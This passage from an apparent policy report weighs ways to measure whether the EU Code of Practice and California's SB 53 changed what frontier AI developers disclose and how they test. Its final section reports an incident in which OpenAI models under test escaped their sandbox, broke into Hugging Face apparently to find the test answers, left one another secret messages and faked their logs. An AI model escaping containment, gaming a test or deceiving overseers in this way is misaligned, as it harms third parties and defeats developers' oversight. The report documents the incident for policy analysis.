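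SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation as such, but it does cover theft by false pretence if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight and the damage is large enough (statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A test of whether a model can trick people out of their money could therefore serve either rule. So could a test of whether a model deceives its developer, since both rules cover loss of control. A researcher counting manipulation tests should leave out both tests.

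The Code covers both manipulation and biological and chemical weapons, while SB 53 covers the weapons but not manipulation, so a researcher can compare tests for the two subjects within the same company. If the Code had an effect, signatories should have added manipulation tests faster than weapons tests since August 2025. The main weakness of this comparison is that a company may have added manipulation tests because its own scientists were already studying manipulation, as may have happened at Google DeepMind.

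The rules also differ on outside testing. The Code requires it for most new models unless the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified, while SB 53 only requires large developers to report how far they involved outside evaluators. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and testing methods. This figure appears in its rules on testing teams, and its rules on external evaluators refer back to it.

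The Code's specific number allows a sharper prediction, that evaluators' access periods should cluster at or just above 20 business days. In an invented example, a company gives evaluators 6, 9, 11 and 14 business days before four releases, then 20, 20, 21 and 23 before four more after signing the Code. The average rises from 10 to 21, but that could happen because more capable models take longer to test. The cluster at 20 would be better evidence of the Code's effect, although a company might also choose 20 business days for convenience, since it is four weeks. Outsiders rarely learn these periods, but signatories describe evaluators' access in their reports to the AI Office, so the office could run this test.

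Some smaller duties in the Code are easier to check:

- Signatories must publish the criteria by which they choose evaluators for free access to a model after its release.
- They must have a public procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, under which the company normally can't delay publication of evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.
- Their frameworks must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached so far.

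SB 53 requires none of these measures. If they appear after August 2025 at the Code's signatories but not at Meta, the Code is a good explanation. Some companies may already have had programmes for outside researchers, so the analyst needs archived copies of their pages and should look for specific details such as the 30 days. A forecast missing from a company's public summary proves little, because the company may have included it in the framework it sends to the AI Office.

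METR's example framework has a key that marks passages derived from the Code or the AI Act. A researcher could make a similar key for SB 53 and count the passages in each developer's framework that match only one rule, although this would measure the frameworks' wording, not the developers' testing.

### Provisions found only in SB 53

SB 53 requires developers to publish their whole framework, while the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. This difference makes a poor test because all seven major developers had already published at least a draft of their framework, leaving almost nothing for SB 53's requirement to change.

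SB 53's more detailed requirements are more promising for a comparison. A developer that redacts part of its published framework must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The Code lets signatories remove sensitive material from their public summaries without such an explanation. If SB 53 had an effect, these explanations should appear from about January 2026. A researcher can check this by comparing each company's redacted documents from before and after that date. The main limitation is that this comparison only works for companies that redact something.

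SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and justify material changes, so they should no longer be replacing published files without notice, as Meta did in March 2025. This is a weaker test of SB 53 because the Code requires a changelog for every update, and a company that already writes one for the AI Office may publish it even if California didn't require it to.

A third difference is that SB 53 calls for developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. The Code also covers models that a company uses itself, but its main report is due when a model goes on the market. The most capable models then need updates at least every six months, with some exceptions. If SB 53 changed behaviour, developers should now assess their unreleased models more regularly than they did in 2025.

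Outsiders can't check this. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The statute also exempts them from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services could count the assessments from January 2026 onward, but it received no summaries before then, so it would need the developers' older records for a baseline.

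SB 53 also requires developers to inform certain employees of their whistleblower rights. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, these are staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company can display a permanent notice in the workplace or send one every year. The Code also mentions an annual notice, but only as an example of a healthy risk culture, though METR describes it as a commitment. A company could satisfy SB 53 and follow the Code's example with the same email.

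A researcher could survey a developer's risk staff in California and London and compare how well the two groups know their rights. SB 53's special protections apply to employees based in California, so awareness should have risen more there. The comparison fails if the company sends everyone the same notice, which would be the easiest way to comply. The researcher would also need a survey from before 2026, or would have to rely on people's memories.

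### Meta

Comparing Meta with the six major signatories can at best show the effect of signing the Code, because the AI Act binds all seven companies. If the Act led all of them to assess risks more thoroughly, this comparison could show no effect even though EU law had a large one.

External evaluation is a better outcome to compare. According to CSIS, the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them but doesn't require outside evaluators. If signing the Code matters, the signatories should have increased their use of outside evaluators more than Meta has since August 2025. SB 53 can't easily explain such a gap if it also covers Meta. It probably does, since Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, but the public estimates that CSIS cites don't include a Meta model above 10^26 operations.

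Meta chose not to sign the Code, which complicates any comparison with the companies that did. If it declined because it planned to do less outside testing than its competitors, the difference in testing would have appeared even without the Code.

Meta is the only company outside the Code, so a single mistake about it can change the result. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compares developers' frameworks with individual measures of the Code. It dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025, while Zhu dates it to 3 February. So the version came out either four days after the Commission published the Code or five months before.

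### Developers between the EU and Californian thresholds

To isolate the effect of SB 53, a researcher would ideally compare the large developers with companies that have EU duties but don't need a framework under SB 53. These companies have a model above 10^25 operations, but either have no model above 10^26 or have revenue of $500 million or less. SB 53's indicator in the earlier equation would then differ between developers in the same month, so the month terms couldn't absorb its whole effect. If SB 53 improved disclosure, the large developers' disclosures should have improved more around January 2026 than those of the comparison companies. The difference would measure what SB 53 adds to the EU duties.

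Around fifteen models fall between the compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and three exceed the higher one, according to a May 2026 count by Epoch AI that CSIS cites. Because those three are xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, CSIS infers that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too narrow, since Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and presumably knows its own compute. Outsiders also struggle to estimate the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which counts towards the Californian threshold. Some of the fifteen models may therefore belong to developers that SB 53 covers because of another model.

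Mistral AI is an obvious candidate for the comparison group. It is on the European Commission's list of signatories, but signing doesn't prove that a company has a model above 10^25 operations. A researcher would have to check whether Mistral has one, how large its largest training run was, and what its revenue was in 2025. Even if Mistral qualifies, it might be a poor match for OpenAI or Google. A company further from the frontier reaches dangerous capabilities later, so its safeguards would probably grow more slowly with or without SB 53.

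There won't be many other candidates. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs said they drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the EU threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones. If the Commission did so by raising the threshold, many of the companies between the two thresholds would lose their EU duties and become unsuitable for the comparison.

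California's compute threshold also separates a company's own models, because SB 53 requires public reports only on those above it. A researcher could check whether a developer's reports improved more for models above the threshold than for those below it. This comparison would remove any trend that affects the whole company. But developers rarely publish their training compute, and larger models usually need more testing anyway.

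### A worked example with manipulation tests

The test based on manipulation is stronger if the researcher compares both subjects and companies, which economists call a triple difference. In the following invented example, the outcome is the average number of tests a company reports for each major model, in the year before August 2025 and the year after.

| Company and subject | Before | After | Change |
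|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories, manipulation | 1 | 7 | +6 |
| Signatories, biological and chemical weapons | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Meta, manipulation | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Meta, biological and chemical weapons | 4 | 5 | +1 |

At the signatories, manipulation tests increased by 4 more than weapons tests. At Meta, they increased by 2 more. The triple difference is

(6 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 2 tests per model

In this example, four causes produced the changes:

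| Cause | Tests added | Where |
|---|---|---|
| General growth in testing | 1 | All companies, both subjects |
| Larger testing teams at the signatories | 1 | Signatories, both subjects |
| Better methods for measuring manipulation | 2 | All companies, manipulation only |
| The Code | 2 | Signatories, manipulation only |

A researcher who looked only at the signatories' manipulation tests would conclude that the Code added 6 tests per model. Subtracting the rise in Meta's manipulation tests gives 3, which still includes the effect of the signatories' larger teams. Subtracting the rise in the signatories' own weapons tests instead gives 4, which still includes the effect of better methods. The triple difference removes both effects and gives the correct answer, 2.

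It can also remove the effect of SB 53. If the law added three weapons tests per model at every company, the calculation would be (6 − 5) − (3 − 4), which is still 2. This works only if SB 53 affected Meta and the signatories equally.

A regression can include separate terms for each company in each month, each subject in each month, and each company's usual level of testing in each subject. The Code's indicator is 1 only for manipulation tests at signatories from August 2025 onward, and no combination of the other terms can reproduce it. The regression can therefore identify the Code's effect even though the Code started for all signatories at once. But the researcher has to assume that, without the Code, the gap between manipulation and weapons tests would have changed by the same amount at Meta and at the signatories.

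The next table shows how far the estimate can be off if something else happens:

| What happens | True effect of the Code on manipulation tests | Triple difference |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption holds | 2 | 2 |
| Meta shrinks its manipulation team and adds two fewer tests | 2 | 4 |
| Meta copies part of the Code and adds one more manipulation test | 2 | 1 |
| The Code also adds one weapons test at the signatories | 2 | 1 |
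| Signatories move staff to manipulation and run one fewer weapons test | 2 | 3 |
| Signatories had planned the two extra manipulation tests before the Code | 0 | 2 |

Some of these are quite likely. Meta may copy parts of the Code to show more easily that it complies with the Act. The Code covers weapons as well as manipulation, and a company with one worldwide compliance process may expand both kinds of testing at once. The estimate is then too low, because the researcher subtracts part of the Code's own effect. Earlier plans and research would make the estimate too high.

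More signatories would hardly improve the precision. Let s² be the variance of the random part of one company's change in the gap between the two kinds of tests. With six signatories and Meta, the variance of the triple difference is s² × (1/6 + 1), or about 1.17s². Adding signatories could never bring it below s², because Meta's random variation would remain. If three of the seven companies hadn't signed, it would be about 0.58s².

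The researcher could also check whether Meta stands out by calculating the triple difference seven times, treating a different company as the non-signatory each time. If the Code had no effect and the companies were otherwise comparable, Meta would still have a one in seven chance, or 14%, of showing the largest estimated effect. This check therefore can't reach the usual 5% level of significance.

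Public documents also may not list all the tests. SB 53's public reports don't have to cover manipulation, and signatories send their full results to the AI Office. If the number of published tests rises, companies may only be publishing more of the tests they already run. The AI Office could count the signatories' tests directly, but it would have to ask Meta for comparable information, since Meta hasn't promised to submit the Code's model reports.

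### Which comparisons are worth making

Regulators could run some comparisons that outsiders can't, but no single regulator has all the data. The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and model reports, which it must handle under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries about internal use. SB 53 allows the state to share incident and whistleblower reports with other state bodies and the federal government, but this provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries or foreign regulators.

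In the table below, a comparison is usable if outsiders can run it with public documents and a clear result would point to one rule. It is weak if a clear result would have other plausible explanations or the data are hard to get. It is unusable if the outcome had almost no room to change or outsiders can't observe what they need.

| Comparison | Rule tested | Who can see the outcome | Rating | Reason |
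|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for choosing evaluators and the 30-day limit on delaying their findings, before and after August 2025 | The Code | Public | Usable | SB 53 has no such duties, and archived pages can reveal earlier practice |
| Explanations of redactions in published frameworks, before and after January 2026 | SB 53 | Public | Usable | The Code doesn't require them, but the test works only for companies that redact |
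| Justifications for changes to frameworks, before and after January 2026 | SB 53 | Public | Weak | The Code also requires a changelog |
| Manipulation tests against weapons tests, at signatories and Meta | The Code | Partly public; AI Office | Weak | It removes many shared trends but depends on a single non-signatory |
| Clustering of evaluators' access at 20 business days | The Code | Mainly the AI Office | Weak | The number is distinctive, but it is only an example and the data are rarely public |
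| Use of external evaluators, at signatories and Meta | Signing the Code | Partly public; AI Office | Weak | The AI Act doesn't require outside evaluators, but Meta chose not to sign |
| Awareness of whistleblower rights, in California and elsewhere | SB 53 | Employees | Weak | Companies may send the same notice to everyone |
| Disclosures by large developers and by companies between the thresholds | SB 53 | Public | Weak | Outsiders can't be sure which companies qualify, and those companies may be far from the frontier |
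| Publication of full frameworks, before and after January 2026 | SB 53 | Public | Unusable | All seven major developers had already published at least a draft |
| Frequency of internal-use assessments, before and after January 2026 | SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Unusable | The summaries are confidential, and the office has none from before 2026 |
| Reports on one developer's models above and below 10^26 operations | SB 53 | Public, but not the models' compute | Unusable | Outsiders can't reliably tell which models are above the threshold |

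## What do changes in published safety documents show?

Developers publish revisions to their safety frameworks, so researchers can compare what a company promised before and after a rule took effect. Three studies have measured such documents systematically. Only one has data from before and after SB 53 took effect, and it finds no clear change. The other two mostly cover documents that companies wrote before the rules applied.

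### How Zhu coded 710 commitments

Zhu's *Silent Revision* draws on a collection of 43 framework files and nine companion documents. Seven of the twelve developers covered had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared the old and new texts for twelve of their revisions and traced 710 commitments.

A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". Zhu looked for each commitment in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't.

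For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn about it. There are three possible answers:

- Announced: the reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. Meta's 2026 changelog, for instance, states that its response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
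- Partially announced: the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework, without saying that the reviews would become less frequent.
- Silent: the account doesn't identify the change at all. In 2025 OpenAI reduced a commitment to enable external research and government access to a discretionary clause on outside testing, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

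The silent revision rate has two versions:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Developers published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contain 392 material changes. Under the strict measure, 252 of the changes (64%, interval 59% to 69%) count as silent, compared with 118 (30%) under the lenient measure. The strict rate fell to 49% when Zhu grouped the changes by document section.

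Zhu's other main finding is that 75% of changes to existing commitments (230 of 306, across all twelve revisions) weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48%.

Zhu also found that, on the strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, which is no real difference. Companies usually mentioned the general subject of a weakening but were less likely to say that they had weakened anything.

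### How reliable the coding is

One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Zhu then had the model repeat the coding three times and re-examined the 249 rows where any run differed from the existing codes. After a further blind check, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because many changes were recoded from silent to partially announced.

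Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Zhu measured each model's agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and 0.92 for both models on what had happened to the commitment. It was 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions.

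Zhu wrote the coding rules, and no other person coded the documents independently. The models that coded them come from one of the companies that published the documents. The findings on weakening are therefore more reliable than those on silence, but other people need to check both.

### The split at SB 53's start date

When Zhu split the eight revisions at 1 January 2026, the strict silent share rose from 0.60 (92 of 153 changes) to 0.67 (160 of 239). It should have fallen if SB 53's duty to justify material changes had made large developers more open about revisions. The weakening share, which covers all twelve revisions, fell from 0.78 to 0.72. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions.

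| Revision | New version | Silent changes (strict) | Rate | Duties in effect by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 44 of 79 | 0.56 | None |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 24 of 42 | 0.57 | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 24 of 32 | 0.75 | EU |
| Microsoft, first to second | February 2026 | 18 of 21 | 0.86 | EU and SB 53 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 58 of 86 | 0.67 | EU and SB 53 |
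| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 54 of 81 | 0.67 | EU and SB 53 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 13 of 27 | 0.48 | EU and SB 53 |
| Naver, first to second | July 2026 | 17 of 24 | 0.71 | EU and SB 53 |

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 0.56 to 0.67, while DeepMind's fell from 0.75 to 0.48. Their combined rate was 0.61 before the date and 0.63 after it. Most of the seven-point rise therefore comes from comparing OpenAI in 2025 with Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver in 2026. SB 53 may not cover Naver, because the law applies only to developers with a model above its compute threshold.

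A rise of this size could also easily occur by chance. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight revisions "before", 11 give a rise in the rate at least as large as the real split does.

The earlier group also mixes two legal situations. Anthropic and OpenAI published their new versions before the Code existed, while DeepMind published its version after the EU duties had begun. To estimate what SB 53 adds to the EU duties, a researcher would need revisions from August to December 2025, and DeepMind's is the only one from those months with a published account. Silence appears to have risen in 2026 if the whole earlier group is the baseline, but to have fallen from 0.75 to 0.67 if the baseline is DeepMind's revision alone.

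SB 53's duty to justify changes may not apply to the largest revision in the later group, Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu traced that policy, but the duty presumably applies to Anthropic's separate compliance framework instead. Tracing the framework would require its earlier versions, which have been withdrawn. Without Anthropic, the rates are 0.65 before and 0.67 after.

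Zhu also left out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts. A redline shows every change, so these revisions would score zero. Four of the five came after SB 53 took effect. Zhu traced one of those four as a check and found five material changes. If each of the five revisions contained that many, including them would lower the rates to 0.58 before and 0.62 after.

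Even a perfect before-and-after comparison might miss SB 53's effect on this measure, because the law requires developers to justify changes but not to list them. A developer that changed ten thresholds and said it had "updated thresholds to reflect new research" might satisfy the law, yet Zhu would count all ten changes as partially announced. Zhu argues that the law should require developers to list every material change and its direction.

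The weakening share is also hard to interpret. Zhu counts xAI's framework of 30 December 2025 as "before", although xAI wrote in it that it complies with SB 53. If that version counts as "after", the shares become 0.80 and 0.71, which makes the law look slightly better. But it isn't clear that SB 53 should reduce weakening, because its penalties for breaking a published framework give developers a reason to remove promises they might not keep.

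### Two revisions that might reflect a rule

xAI's December 2025 revision stands out from its others. Of its nine material changes, five were new commitments, three were strengthenings and only one was a weakening. In August 2025, by contrast, xAI had weakened 17 commitments and strengthened 10.

SB 53 is still the best explanation for the December additions, though some of them may describe practices xAI already had. The revision was small and came only four months after the previous one, so other changes had less time to build up.

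The pattern didn't last, either. In xAI's June 2026 revision, published with SB 53 in force, Zhu counted 24 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and 10 additions. This version was also the first to cite the Code. xAI may have loosened its commitments while adapting to the Code's terms, or for reasons unrelated to any rule.

Meta's revision of April 2026 contains by far the most new commitments: 57 of its 81 material changes are additions. The old framework had 49 commitments, so the new one has roughly twice as many. Several explanations are possible:

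- SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must address, and this was Meta's first new version since the law passed. But Meta published it 96 days after the law took effect, whereas Anthropic and xAI published theirs shortly before. A company writing mainly to comply would probably have finished by January.
- As a non-signatory, Meta had good reason to write down how its own measures meet the EU's AI Act, and enforcement was only four months away.
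- Meta hadn't issued a new version for 14 months, so it may have been catching up with its own practices or with competitors' frameworks.

The content of the additions might distinguish between these explanations, although the total of 57 can't. Zhu has released the coding sheet, including the text of each commitment, so a researcher could mark every addition as matching SB 53 only, the Code only, both or neither. Many matches with SB 53 alone would support the first explanation. If many additions matched neither, that would suggest Meta had expanded the framework for its own reasons.

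### Do developers now explain their changes?

A simpler test of SB 53 is whether a developer publishes any account of a revision. Across all 19 labelled revisions in Zhu's collection, developers published an account of six of the nine made before 2026 and nine of the ten made since. The share rose even though no developer changed its practice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an account every time, before and after SB 53 took effect, and xAI never did. OpenAI revised its framework only before that date, while Meta, Microsoft and Naver issued their first labelled revisions after it.

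xAI's revision of June 2026 is the clearest case of SB 53 not having the expected effect. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it and found no public explanation of them. This doesn't prove a violation, because SB 53 doesn't define which modifications are material, and Zhu's definition applies to single commitments rather than to the whole framework.

Zhu also found nine published files that developers had replaced without notice between July 2024 and August 2025, and none replaced in 2026. But the last replacement came four months before SB 53 took effect, and most of the nine made only minor corrections, such as fixing a misspelt name. Only Meta's, from March 2025, materially changed a commitment, so the comparison for material changes is between one case and none.

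Meta published a changelog with the next version of its safety document. The Code requires changelogs only from signatories, and Meta is not one, so SB 53 is the more likely legal cause. However, companies published changelogs for major revisions before any law required them, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### Scores from before the rules applied

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation focused on AI risk management, scored the frameworks of the same twelve developers. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. Each criterion is scored from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary), and vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than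 a firm promise.

The median overall score was 18%, and the lowest was Cohere's 8%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%. The seven major developers scored as follows:

| Developer | Score | Version scored |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | May 2025 |
| OpenAI | 33% | April 2025 |
| Meta | 21% | February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | September 2025 |
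| Microsoft | 18% | February 2025 |
| Amazon | 18% | February 2025 |
| xAI | 16% | August 2025 |

Five of these seven versions were published before the Code, and all seven were published before SB 53 took effect. The low scores are therefore a baseline for later comparisons and don't show that the rules failed.

xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions during the study, both after the EU duties had begun, and lost points on several criteria. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues describe only losses and give no total scores for the older versions, so the overall scores may have fallen by less than these examples suggest, or even risen. A signatory might also have moved details from its public framework into the one it sends to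 the AI Office, in which case the public score would fall although the regulator had learned more.

Stelling and colleagues have since updated the paper to mention version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, but they didn't score it. They intend to keep their method fixed, so scoring the 2026 frameworks on the same criteria would give a proper before-and-after comparison. The comparison would still measure the combined effect of the rules and everything else that changed.

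*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of disclosures. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, including some on training data, energy use, risk tests and usage policies. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41, close to the 2023 first edition's 37. Stanford University's AI institute announced the results on 9 December 2025 under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

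The companies and the research team prepared the underlying reports in May and June 2025, before the Commission published the final Code, so the publication date does not show that transparency fell after the Code appeared and SB 53 passed. Companies could respond to their draft scores in August and September, when the average rose by almost 10 points. These late additions are the only part of the result that the EU duties could easily have influenced, and the companies were also answering the researchers' questions at the time.

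The fall also reflects changes in the index itself. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were the same as in 2024. Wan and colleagues deliberately made several indicators harder to meet. They also added four companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Only seven companies wrote their own reports, down from 14 a year earlier, and companies that write their own tend to score higher. Mistral AI, which didn't submit a report, lost 37 points, more than any other company.

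Some of the decline is real, since Wan and colleagues found companies that no longer disclose information they once published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The averages don't show how much of the 17-point fall comes from such cases.

Wan and colleagues also report that signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mainly because they said more about how people may use their models. Since the companies had disclosed most of this information before they could sign, signing can't explain most of the gap. More open companies were probably more willing to sign. Comparing signatories with other companies in 2026 without these earlier scores could make this existing difference look like an effect of the Code.

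The 2025 index appears to be the latest edition. A new one would help researchers study the rules only if it kept the same indicators. Most of these cover subjects that SB 53 and the Code's safety chapter barely address, so researchers should look separately at the few that overlap, such as risk thresholds, outside evaluation and protection against model theft.

### Which disclosures a rule can take credit for

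The documents support a few specific claims about individual companies, but none about the industry as a whole.

| Disclosure outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a compliance framework in December 2025 | SB 53 |
| xAI adds commitments in December 2025 | SB 53, at least for the wording |
| xAI cites the Code in June 2026 | The Code |
| OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 | The Code and SB 53 together |
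| Microsoft reviews its framework less often from February 2026 | Regulation, but not clearly one rule |
| Meta adds 57 commitments in April 2026 | Unclear until someone compares the additions with each rule |
| The share of silent changes rises in 2026 | No identifiable cause |
| The average transparency score falls in 2025 | Neither rule, for the most part, because the data are too early |

All of these outcomes concern what companies publish. They don't show whether any company now tests its models more thoroughly or protects them better.

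Suppose a developer follows 80 safety practices and lists 50 of them in its framework. When SB 53 takes effect, its lawyers expand the framework to 100 commitments, made up of the 80 existing practices, 5 new ones and 15 that staff don't carry out. The number of commitments has doubled, but the number of practices it follows has risen by only 6%. A researcher with only the two documents couldn't distinguish this developer from one that had introduced 50 new practices.

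A shorter framework doesn't prove that conduct has become less safe, either. A company may remove a promise it never kept, or stop describing a practice it still follows. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores can underrate companies with good internal practices and sparse documents, and overrate those that promise a lot and don't follow through. Under their criteria, a company also gets credit for having a threshold, even one too high to catch a dangerous model.

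They cite xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 as an example of poor follow-through. xAI had committed to sharing test results, but it released the model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results). The case isn't clear-cut, because xAI's draft framework at the time applied only to future models. But it shows how a company can score points for a commitment that has no effect on its current product.

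Rankings also change when researchers consider more than the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence such as safety research and model cards, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. Meta made more explicit promises in its framework, but its wider safety record was much weaker by AI Lab Watch's standards.

Meta's new framework has about twice as many commitments as the old one, but it also replaces "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models. Zhu coded this change as a weakening overall, but partly a strengthening because Meta now also requires strong evidence that the mitigations withstand attacks. Whether Meta's releases become more dangerous depends on how well those mitigations work, which a count of commitments doesn't measure.

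## Can an effect on incidents or harm be detected?

The Code and SB 53 are meant to make catastrophes less likely, so the most direct test would be whether fewer dangerous incidents happen once the rules apply. Researchers can't run that test yet, because catastrophes are too rare to show a trend and nobody outside the companies knows how many smaller incidents there are.

### Why reports don't measure incidents

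An incident enters the statistics only if somebody notices it and then reports it:

reports = incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

A rule can change all three terms. It may prevent incidents, lead developers to monitor their models more closely, and oblige them to report incidents they used to keep quiet. Suppose developers have 40 incidents a year, notice half of them, and report a fifth of those they notice. That gives 4 reports. The table shows four ways to get from 4 reports to 6.

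| What happens | Incidents | Share detected | Share of detected incidents reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 50% | 20% | 4 |
| A law halves incidents and triples reporting | 20 | 50% | 60% | 6 |
| A law raises reporting by half and prevents nothing | 40 | 50% | 30% | 6 |
| A law improves monitoring and prevents nothing | 40 | 75% | 20% | 6 |
| There is no law, but wider use of AI causes more incidents | 60 | 50% | 20% | 6 |

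A law that halves incidents can therefore raise the count by 50%, and so can a law that prevents nothing.

The counts alone only loosely limit how much the number of incidents may have changed. If detection and reporting haven't got worse, between 10% and 100% of incidents are now reported. Six reports could then come from between 6 and 60 incidents, so the change could be anything from an 85% fall to a 50% rise.

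Improvements in AI could also hide a law's effect on incidents. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) predicts that incidents such as unauthorised access to outside databases will become more frequent and more serious as AI improves. It also describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. By that standard, an increase in incident reports could be a sign that the law is working.

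### What a year without a catastrophe shows

Counting only catastrophes avoids much of the reporting problem, because a disaster that kills more than 50 people is hard to hide, even if people disagree about whether an AI model caused it. But suppose a year passes without one. If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a year would happen only 5% of the time:

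e^(−λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

A year without a catastrophe therefore excludes only average rates above about three a year, which hardly anyone would have expected in the first place. Much lower rates would still be alarming, and they fit a quiet year well:

| Average rate of catastrophes | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|
| 3 a year | 5% |
| 1 a year | 37% |
| 1 in 10 years | 90% |
| 1 in 100 years | 99% |

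Ruling out a rate of one catastrophe every ten years would take 30 years without a catastrophe. The rate would also have to stay constant throughout, which is unlikely while AI capabilities are growing so fast.

A year without a catastrophe is even weaker evidence about a law's effect. Suppose SB 53 either does nothing or halves the rate of catastrophes from 0.2 a year to 0.1. The chance of a year without one is 82% if the law does nothing and 90% if it works. After one such year, someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability that the law works from 50% to about 52%.

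A researcher could instead compare the number of catastrophes in equally long periods before and after the law. If the law had no effect, each catastrophe would be equally likely to fall in either period. Even if all the catastrophes came before the law, there would have to be at least six for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The chance of all six falling in the same period is 3.1%, compared with 6.25% for five. Presumably there were no AI catastrophes on this scale before the 2025 rules, so the number could not fall.

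### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Smaller incidents are common enough to count, at least in principle. The best-known one happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the models' usual safety filters and was relying on an isolated test environment. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

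Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). The office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

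The text of the law, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if someone is killed or injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk that actually leads to harm
- a frontier model escaping control, if this kills or injures someone
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such deception and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

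The intrusion apparently injured nobody, and the damage seems to have been far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The remaining item is deception, where I think the case is closer than the state's answer suggests. The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. The answer may then depend on whether the episode showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase the law doesn't define.

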